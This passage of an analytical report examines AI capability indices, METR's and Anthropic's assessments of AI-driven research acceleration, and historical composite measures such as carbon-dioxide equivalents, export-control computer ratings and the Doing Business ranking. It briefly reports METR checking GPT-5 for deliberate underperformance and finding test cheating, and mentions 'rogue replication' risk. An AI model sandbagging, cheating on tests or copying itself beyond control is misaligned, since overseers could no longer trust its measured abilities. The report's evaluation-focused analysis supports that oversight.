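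A link between two series can also fail if too few items appear in both. Zhu's prices come from archived web pages through July 2026 and from a live source in August. Only nine of July's 295 listings appeared in August under the same label. The typical model's price had not changed, yet including August would have raised the estimated annual fall in prices from 40% to 52%. Zhu ended the main analysis in July because the August movement reflected the change of source.

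Nearly the same thing can happen with tests. Four tests, with 35% of the weight, carried over unchanged from version 4.3 to 5.0, which is enough for a rough link. No tests carried over unchanged from January to October, so a reviewer would have to link each version in between, and every link would add some error. A maintainer can keep the link strong by replacing a few tests at a time and running both versions on the same models for a while.

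### Agreement on rank and disagreement on distance

Fixed and estimated weights put models in nearly the same order. Zhang and colleagues also built an item-response scale from the company's test results. Within each version of the Intelligence Index, the rank correlation between this scale and the index ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. Single tests agree less, with a median rank correlation of 0.81 between two anchors in Zhu's data.

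Like the correlations within Epoch AI's index, these figures overstate the agreement, because both studies include models of very different ages and the first compares tests run by the same company. The ranking of the best models is much less certain. In October, six models each had the top score on at least one of the index's nine tests.

Two indices can rank models in the same order but disagree about the distances between them. Models with scores of 50, 55 and 60 on one index might have 50, 59 and 60 on another, and the rank correlation would still be 1. In Zhu's study, removing the six suspect anchors left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But the estimated rate at which prices fell, which depends on the distances between models, went from 53% a year to 30% under one standard correction for measurement error. Under the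 method that Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate changed less, from 40% to 29%, and that difference could be due to chance.

### When the components point in opposite directions

An average is easiest to interpret when its components tend to rise together, as most capability tests do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that models scoring higher on some tend to score lower on others. Two of the benchmarks give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and their results correlate at 0.89. A third gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the first two are between −0.67 and −0.77. A single underlying quality explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%.

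Suppose a model scores 70% on both refusal tests and 80% on the third test, for an average of 73%. Its developer then makes it refuse far more often, and the scores change to 90%, 90% and 50%. The average rises to 77%, although the only change is that the model is more reluctant to answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined safety score involves a decision about how much each behaviour matters, and they recommend reporting each ability separately.

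The Intelligence Index has a small conflict of this kind in AA-Omniscience. Ten of its 15 points reward correct answers, and the other five reward a low "hallucination rate". This rate is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. A model that answers everything and gets 40% right scores four points, while a model that declines every question scores five. If the first model declined every question it would have gotten wrong, it would score nine points without answering any more questions correctly. Under a ceiling on the index, that gain in honesty would put the developer five points closer to the limit.

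## Capability measures in AI companies' safety decisions

Several AI companies have promised in writing to take certain precautions once their models reach certain abilities, and they test new models for those abilities. This is the closest existing practice to reviewing a pledge against a capability number. Each company writes its own rule, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, sometimes with an outside evaluator checking its work.

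### METR's assessment of GPT-5

In August 2025, METR used its time-horizon metric in this way for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, and METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from the automation of AI research or from "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control.

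A short time horizon is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading.

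Three months later, METR extended the conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). METR considered it a low-risk step because the horizon was on trend and OpenAI had not made any risk-critical changes to the model's design, its training incentives or what it could act on. This reasoning assumes that if one model is safe, a slightly better one built in the same way probably is too, which becomes less certain as the steps get larger. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, about 12 hours, more than five times GPT-5's. METR had warned in 2025 that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

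### Anthropic's thresholds in hours

Anthropic has also expressed thresholds in hours of human work. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published document about the model and its tests, Anthropic reports how recent models scored on several AI research tasks and how many hours of skilled human work a given score corresponds to.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
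|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

Anthropic calls these "rule-out" tests. Failing them shows that a model is too weak to automate research, but passing doesn't show that it can. Because recent models pass nearly all of them, Anthropic no longer uses the results to decide whether a model has crossed the research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities.

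The decision on Mythos Preview therefore rested mainly on experience of using it. Anthropic's staff used the model every day, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. One of 18 employees surveyed thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

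### A private version of the index

With many tests saturated, Anthropic began to track how fast its models were improving. It used the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and added its own data to create the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Most of the roughly 300 models in the AECI come from the data that Epoch AI publishes, but Anthropic keeps most of the index's several hundred benchmarks to itself.

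The public and private data share only a few models and tests, so the link between them is weak. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones, and gave the index its own name to avoid confusion. The two indices agree within two points on four older OpenAI models, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on new Claude models, whose scores depend more on internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview on Substack, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would make their scores higher than those from independent tests.

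Anthropic checks for acceleration by plotting the score of each model that advanced the company's own frontier, using the model's best setting. It then picks a date, fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier releases Anthropic used as the break. Such a fit includes few models, and the latest score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It used the ones its staff regularly track and acknowledged that these are also a selection.

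### What a steeper line can prove

Anthropic's policy concerns AI speeding up AI research, so the evidence has to show both that capabilities are improving faster and that AI is the cause. Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview but denied that AI had doubled the pace. Staff who had worked on the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advances were secret.

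The slope is also backward-looking. It reflects help from earlier models, but the decision was about what Mythos Preview might contribute to its successors. When Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

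Anthropic also made a quantitative argument. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but they still had to wait for computers to test their ideas. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled overall progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much lower figure. Capability depends on both better methods and more computation for training, so if computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers need both labour and computation to find those methods. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speedup needed in methods. New ideas also get harder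 to find, so Cotra estimates that the requirement rises to about tenfold after several months of faster progress.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold productivity gain from their best internal model. That is enough to double the pace of progress by Cotra's estimate. Anthropic's earlier figures imply a smaller speedup. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain doubles the pace, the power is about 0.19 and a 12-fold gain makes progress only 1.6 times as fast.

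The 12-fold figure is very weak evidence because it comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools were making them faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason not to base a threshold on how productive people feel.

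### A threshold of two

According to Cotra, under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic will treat progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computation or other inputs. Few other safety commitments depend on the growth rate of a capability measure.

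In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the February edition of Anthropic's regular risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

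By August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before (Benzinga, 2026). METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

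The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the error in any of these measures, but it determines whether a company has reached its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

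### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

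METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or three. The AECI provided the main public evidence:

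| Analysis of the AECI | Rate since October 2025, relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range under alternative assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is wider because METR also varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 over the other values in that range.

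METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers. Only the first explanation would weaken the main finding.

The acceleration figure also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration becomes 1.6-fold.

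METR was confident that training computation had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It thought other factors, such as hiring, probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, and the other factors alone 1.2 times as fast. A strict reader of the policy could therefore say that AI had not doubled progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reads the policy more loosely and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

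Readers can't check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic argued that this information could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that a redaction affected its findings and describe in general terms what was missing, but it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

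Anthropic's argument has some merit, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would defeat the purpose of the review. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR, which has to keep on good terms with the companies it examines. METR itself noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

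### Google DeepMind's index

Google DeepMind reached a different answer to the same question. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" from automated research. It also finds that AI has begun to automate some parts of the work, but people are still involved.

Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the index had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of the production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment. Anthropic had attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to human research. Both companies used information from outside their index to explain a score above its trend line.

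About six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October finding. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes an interview in which he described recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true if AI now does much of the work needed just to maintain the old pace, or if the situation changed quickly in the autumn. His wording may also have been looser than the safety report's. A steadily rising index doesn't show which explanation is right.

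Nor can the two private indices show which company is progressing faster. Each compares a company with its own past. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain eight points a year and now gain 15, while Google's have always gained 16. Anthropic would report an acceleration of 1.9 and Google would report none, but Google would still be slightly faster. (These figures are invented, and they assume that a point means the same on both indices.)

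In reality the points also differ, because each company uses its own tests. A ratio of slopes removes the difference in units, since it stays the same if every score is doubled, but it still depends on what the tests cover. If one company tests mostly coding and the other tests a wider range of skills, rapid progress in coding raises the first company's index more. Including unreleased models, or dating a model from its first internal use instead of its launch, can also change the slope. To compare the two companies, someone would have to run all their models, released and unreleased, on the same tests, date them by the same rule and apply the same formula.

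### Models that outsiders don't see

The estimated acceleration of Anthropic's progress was higher when unreleased models were included. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure was about 1.7 in a later system card and 1.9 in METR's assessment, which included newer internal models. Mowshowitz argues that with only the public models, it was possible to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had similarly suggested that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model and that progress might slow again. The newer models made a lasting change in the rate more plausible.

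METR placed an unreleased model on the trend using the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. A public index uses the release date and, like METR's time horizons, leaves out models that a company never releases.

The lag causes a larger error when progress is fast. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and its models improve by 14 points a year, the public index is seven points behind the company's real position. If the rate doubles, the same delay puts the index 14 points behind. Companies might also hold models back for longer as the models become more powerful, and the public index would then show progress slowing down when it was speeding up.

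An agreement could make this worse. If states promised to keep released models below a ceiling, a company could comply while continuing to improve its models in private. It could even use its strongest model to build the next one, which Anthropic's threshold is meant to detect. The pledge could avoid this by also covering models in internal use, but then every company that might have such a model would need to give a reviewer the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic.

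## Three composite measures that governments have relied on

Governments relied on composite measures long before anyone proposed an index of AI capability. Climate negotiators add up different greenhouse gases in a common unit, export control officials rated computers with a formula, and the World Bank ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a business. For each measure, someone had to choose weights or limits that others could dispute.

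### Carbon dioxide equivalents

A country that emits several greenhouse gases reports their total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. To convert a gas, its statisticians multiply the tonnes emitted by the gas's global warming potential, or GWP:

GWP over H years = heat that one tonne of the gas traps in H years ÷ heat that one tonne of carbon dioxide traps in H years

Carbon dioxide has a GWP of one by definition, and the conventional period is 100 years (GHG Management Institute, *Which methane GWP value do I use?*). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, revises the values in its major reports. The table converts one tonne of methane into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

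| IPCC report | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 56 | 21 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 |
| 2021 | 81 | 28 |

The 100-year value rose by a third between 1995 and 2013 as scientists revised their estimates, but changing the period makes a much bigger difference. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but stays in the atmosphere for only about 12 years on average, so it traps about four fifths of its 100-year heat total in the first 20 years. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer and keeps trapping heat. The IPCC's *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021) also include 500-year values, and over that period a tonne of methane counts as only about eight tonnes of carbon dioxide.

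The choice of period can reverse a comparison. Suppose country A emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and half a million tonnes of methane a year, and country B emits 80 million and one million. Over 100 years, A's total is 114 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and B's is 108 million. Over 20 years, A's is 141 million and B's is 161 million. Science can't settle which country is the bigger polluter, because the answer depends on how much people care about warming in the next few decades compared with warming later.

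Farmers have a different complaint, which is that the usual conversion treats every tonne of methane as adding further warming. Methane from a herd of constant size adds little, because it mostly replaces older methane that has broken down. The conversion also understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years, according to a passage of the IPCC's 2021 report that the farming news site Agriland quotes. An alternative called GWP* gives more weight to changes in the rate of emission. It favours countries that have long kept large herds and counts heavily against poorer countries that are only starting to build them up.

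The parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) decide which values are official. The UNFCCC's *Common metrics* traces the practice to the parties' first conference, in 1995, which allowed countries to report with the IPCC's 100-year values. The Kyoto Protocol then put the method into practice. In 2013 the parties told developed countries to switch to the values from the IPCC's 2007 report, starting in 2015. In 2022 they adopted the values from the 2013 report for all countries, until they decide otherwise. They left out a slightly higher value for methane from fossil fuels, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide whatever its source. A UNFCCC negotiating draft also let parties report additional metrics, which would accommodate critics of the 100-year convention without changing the official total.

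These decisions lag behind the science. Until 2015, developed countries counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, although the IPCC had put the figure at 25 since 2007. But they all used the same outdated value, so their totals were at least comparable.

Changing the values also does little to distort the record. Suppose a country emits 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.8 million tonnes of methane every year. When methane's value goes from 25 to 28, the country's total rises from 100 million tonnes to 102.4 million, though its emissions haven't changed. Because its inventory lists each gas separately, statisticians can remove the false increase by recalculating the earlier years with the new value.

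A contested weighting can therefore serve an agreement for decades if the parties adopt it by decision. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise name one version of an index and keep it until they agreed on another. But they would find it much harder to recalculate earlier results after a change, because developers stop serving old models.

### Computer performance in export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 33 in 2002 and 40 by 2006, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report to the US Congress, explains that the members agree by consensus on which goods to list, but each state makes its own licensing decisions and the others can't overturn them. The list includes powerful computers because engineers can use them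 to design weapons and simulate nuclear explosions.

For more than a decade, governments rated these machines by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a US regulation, contains the full method. It starts with the theoretical performance (TP) of each processor:

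TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

R is the rate at which the processor can carry out operations, in millions per second, and WL is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. At 64 bits the bracket equals one, and at 32 bits it equals two thirds, so operations on shorter numbers count for less. The formula then combines the processors, with the fastest first:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + … + Cn × TPn

If the processors share memory, each C is 0.75, so four processors of 1,000 MTOPS each have a CTP of 1,000 + 3 × 750, or 3,250 MTOPS. If they only exchange data over a connection, C drops in steps from 0.75 to 0.30 as the number of processors grows, and drops further if the connection is slow.

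Exporters needed a licence for any computer whose CTP exceeded a limit that depended on the destination. McLoughlin and Fergusson record how the US limit changed. The figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
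| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew almost a thousandfold in about ten years, doubling roughly once a year. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a limit on the time horizon would have to grow that much in three years to keep up.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the reason for the October 2000 rule. Officials had set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 they expected from a common type of machine in early 2001, but by then they were already raising it to 85,000. In 2004 a new desktop computer typically had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

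Market forecasts could also overestimate how soon powerful computers would be widely available. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the rise to 190,000, which followed a letter from an industry coalition. The government had told Congress that servers of about this power, with 32 Intel Itanium processors, would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named and found only one making such a server.

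The limit followed the computer market so closely that it no longer reflected the military risk. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS by looking at the market and at what the government could control, not at military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the department's own computing needs. A 2001 report from the US nuclear weapons agency had found that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers, and the sale of faster computers did not raise that threshold.

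The State Department replied that a limit is no use if buyers can get round it by linking smaller machines together. The evidence partly supported this. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. But clusters were harder to operate, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they were not as capable as a single high-performance computer.

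The states also used different thresholds at times. When the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 in January 2002, the other Wassenaar states stayed at 28,000, so American companies could sell a wider range of machines without a licence. The group adopted the American figure that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). If each state could interpret an AI ceiling for itself, each would be similarly tempted to loosen it before the others did.

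By then hardly anyone defended MTOPS. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had called it a poor benchmark in 1995, and experts meeting in 1997 found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its calculated performance by a factor of two. MTOPS survived partly because a 1998 US law referred to it, and the Commerce Department said in 2002 that only a change in the law could replace it. Some supporters thought a flawed benchmark was better than none.

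In December 2005 the Wassenaar states agreed on a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP). It is much simpler:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is now the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A processor that can perform 10 billion such operations a second has an R of 0.01, so it adds 0.009 weighted teraflops to the computer's total if it is a vector processor and 0.003 if it is not. A computer would need 84 of these vector processors, or 250 of the others, to reach the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

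The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two main reasons for the change. First, cheap processors had become very good at the short-number operations used in multimedia. CTP counted these operations, so it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. Second, CTP treated vector supercomputers much like collections of ordinary chips, although the vector machines mattered more for national security. The new weights also involved judgement, and the bureau called 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how the two kinds of machine compared across a range of uses.

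This re-basing changed the policy as well as the unit. Every computer below the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was also below the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, and so were some computers above the old limit. The bureau expected 90% fewer licence applications. For the technology used to develop and build such computers, the same limit of 190,000 MTOPS became 0.1 weighted teraflops. If an AI agreement changed its index, negotiators could loosen a ceiling in the same way while appearing only to convert it. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had again failed to give Congress the full justification that the law required.

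Even with the better formula, the limit went out of date. The Wassenaar states raised it in 2009 (Bureau of Industry and Security) and again in 2015 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, Federal Register, 2016). According to a US rule published in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), a single processor was expected to reach two weighted teraflops within a year, more than twice the 2006 limit for an entire computer.

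Any fixed threshold on a fast-changing quantity will have this problem, whatever formula it uses. Parties could write scheduled increases into the agreement, but then the limit would only track an expected trend. Or they could set the limit at a level they consider dangerous and accept that it will restrict more and more ordinary products. The computer controls did neither consistently, so exporters and security officials argued anew over every increase.

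Companies can also design around a precise formula. After the United States restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, Nvidia developed the A800 and H800 to comply with the limits. A year later, Export Compliance Daily reported, officials added a "performance density threshold" to cover those chips.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank published *Doing Business* for 17 years. It compared business regulations for local firms in 190 economies and encouraged countries to compete, according to the Bank's own description in The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review*. In its later editions, the Bank gave a country a score from 0 to 100 on each indicator:

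score = 100 × (worst − country's value) ÷ (worst − best)

If starting a business takes one day in the best country and 101 days in the worst, a country where it takes 21 days scores 80. The World Bank averaged the indicators within each of ten topics, such as paying taxes and getting credit, then averaged the topic scores with equal weights and ranked the countries by the result.

Many countries had similar scores, so a small change could move a country several places in the ranking. A country could also improve and still drop if those ranked near it improved more. This happened to China in the draft of the 2018 edition, which put it 85th, down from 78th.

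In 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how figures in two editions were changed. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews. The lawyers found that in 2017 Chinese officials repeatedly complained about their country's rank while the Bank's leaders were negotiating with member states, including China, for more capital. They did not accuse the Chinese officials of doing anything improper.

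According to Machen and colleagues, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to test what would happen if it added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected the change for political reasons. The team also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average, but that would have raised other countries too. Finally, a few team leaders looked for individual figures they could plausibly question. They changed three, which added almost one point to China's score and put it back at 78th.

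One of those figures depended on how to interpret a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so the team could raise China's score without changing any other country's. A change to the general formula would have been visible in many countries' results. AI tests involve similar judgement calls, such as METR's decisions about whether a run counts as cheating.

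The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021) reported that Georgieva said she disagreed with the findings. By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and decided the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

The changes in the 2020 edition had other motives. The draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who by then ran it, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place, and the team altered Saudi Arabia's data. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that the ranking covered. Djankov told the investigators that two other officials had pushed to change the Saudi data. Those officials denied suggesting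 that Jordan should lose first place.

Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local experts who supplied the country's data. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms. Djankov still had the team leave out reforms on three topics, which alone lowered Azerbaijan's score by almost two points. He also brought forward a change of method that lowered it further. Djankov maintained that the result was more accurate, and the staff who objected could not point to a written rule against late changes. Even a maintainer acting on honest suspicion can damage a measure this way, because outsiders can't tell whether a late change was made to correct the score or to do someone a favour.

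Staff had reported the problems internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Many told the investigators that they had feared retaliation, especially those on short contracts. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made the matter public that August, and the Bank paused the next edition while it carried out reviews and audits. On 16 September 2021 its board authorised the release of the lawyers' findings, in the *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021), and the Bank discontinued the report.

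The Bank had been warned about this. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, its former chief economist, Romer, recalls expressing "deep concern about the ease with which country rankings could be manipulated". The people who maintain a ranking that matters to states come under pressure, and at the Bank much of that pressure came from its own managers, who needed the goodwill of the countries it was rating. Today's makers of AI measures are in a similar position with AI companies, because some of them depend on those companies for access or money.

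Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and keeping the rankings within the team until they were final. They also suggested giving outside researchers the underlying data after each edition. These safeguards would also work for an AI index, except that its maintainer could not safely publish the test questions.

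## Who could maintain an international index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is the only intergovernmental organisation that has published its own ratings of AI capability. Its 38 member states are mostly wealthy democracies and do not include China. The OECD also runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and *From PISA to AI* describes the long-term aim of the ratings work as "a PISA for AI".

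### How the OECD rates AI

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, rate AI in nine domains on scales from one to five. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages. At level 5, AI would match every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD spent five years developing the scales with more than 50 experts and still calls them a beta version.

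A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the experts used formal tests where they could, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. They had decades of benchmarks for language and vision, but they relied on their own judgement for social interaction and creativity because no formal assessments existed. The table summarises the ratings and reasons in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which describes AI as of November 2024.

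| Domain | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models have broad knowledge but reason weakly and invent facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | They remember earlier exchanges but perceive little of a social situation |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs excel in narrow fields |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program, found surprising strategies |
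| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models judge their own knowledge poorly |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | They generalise well but can't learn as they go |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work in controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots can't yet do multi-step tasks reliably |

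Each rating is based on the best AI of any kind. For creativity, that is AlphaZero, which dates from 2017, and the experts put language models one level below it. Language models could therefore catch up with AlphaZero without changing the published rating.

### Too coarse and too slow for reviewing pledges

An expert panel can describe abilities that nobody knows how to test yet, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of questions as a benchmark is. But it still needs evidence that AI has those abilities. The OECD plans to base its updates partly on benchmarks linked to its scales, and those benchmarks saturate like any others. The scales also end at human equivalence, so two systems that surpassed people would get the same rating, although the OECD may later add superhuman abilities.

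The levels are too coarse for a stocktake. All nine ratings were 2 or 3, partly because the experts put past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top. If AI rose steadily by one level every four years, a review after two years would have an even chance of recording no change. Borderline ratings would also be fragile. If 16 of 30 experts favoured level 3 and 14 favoured level 2, the majority would reverse if two experts switched to level 2.

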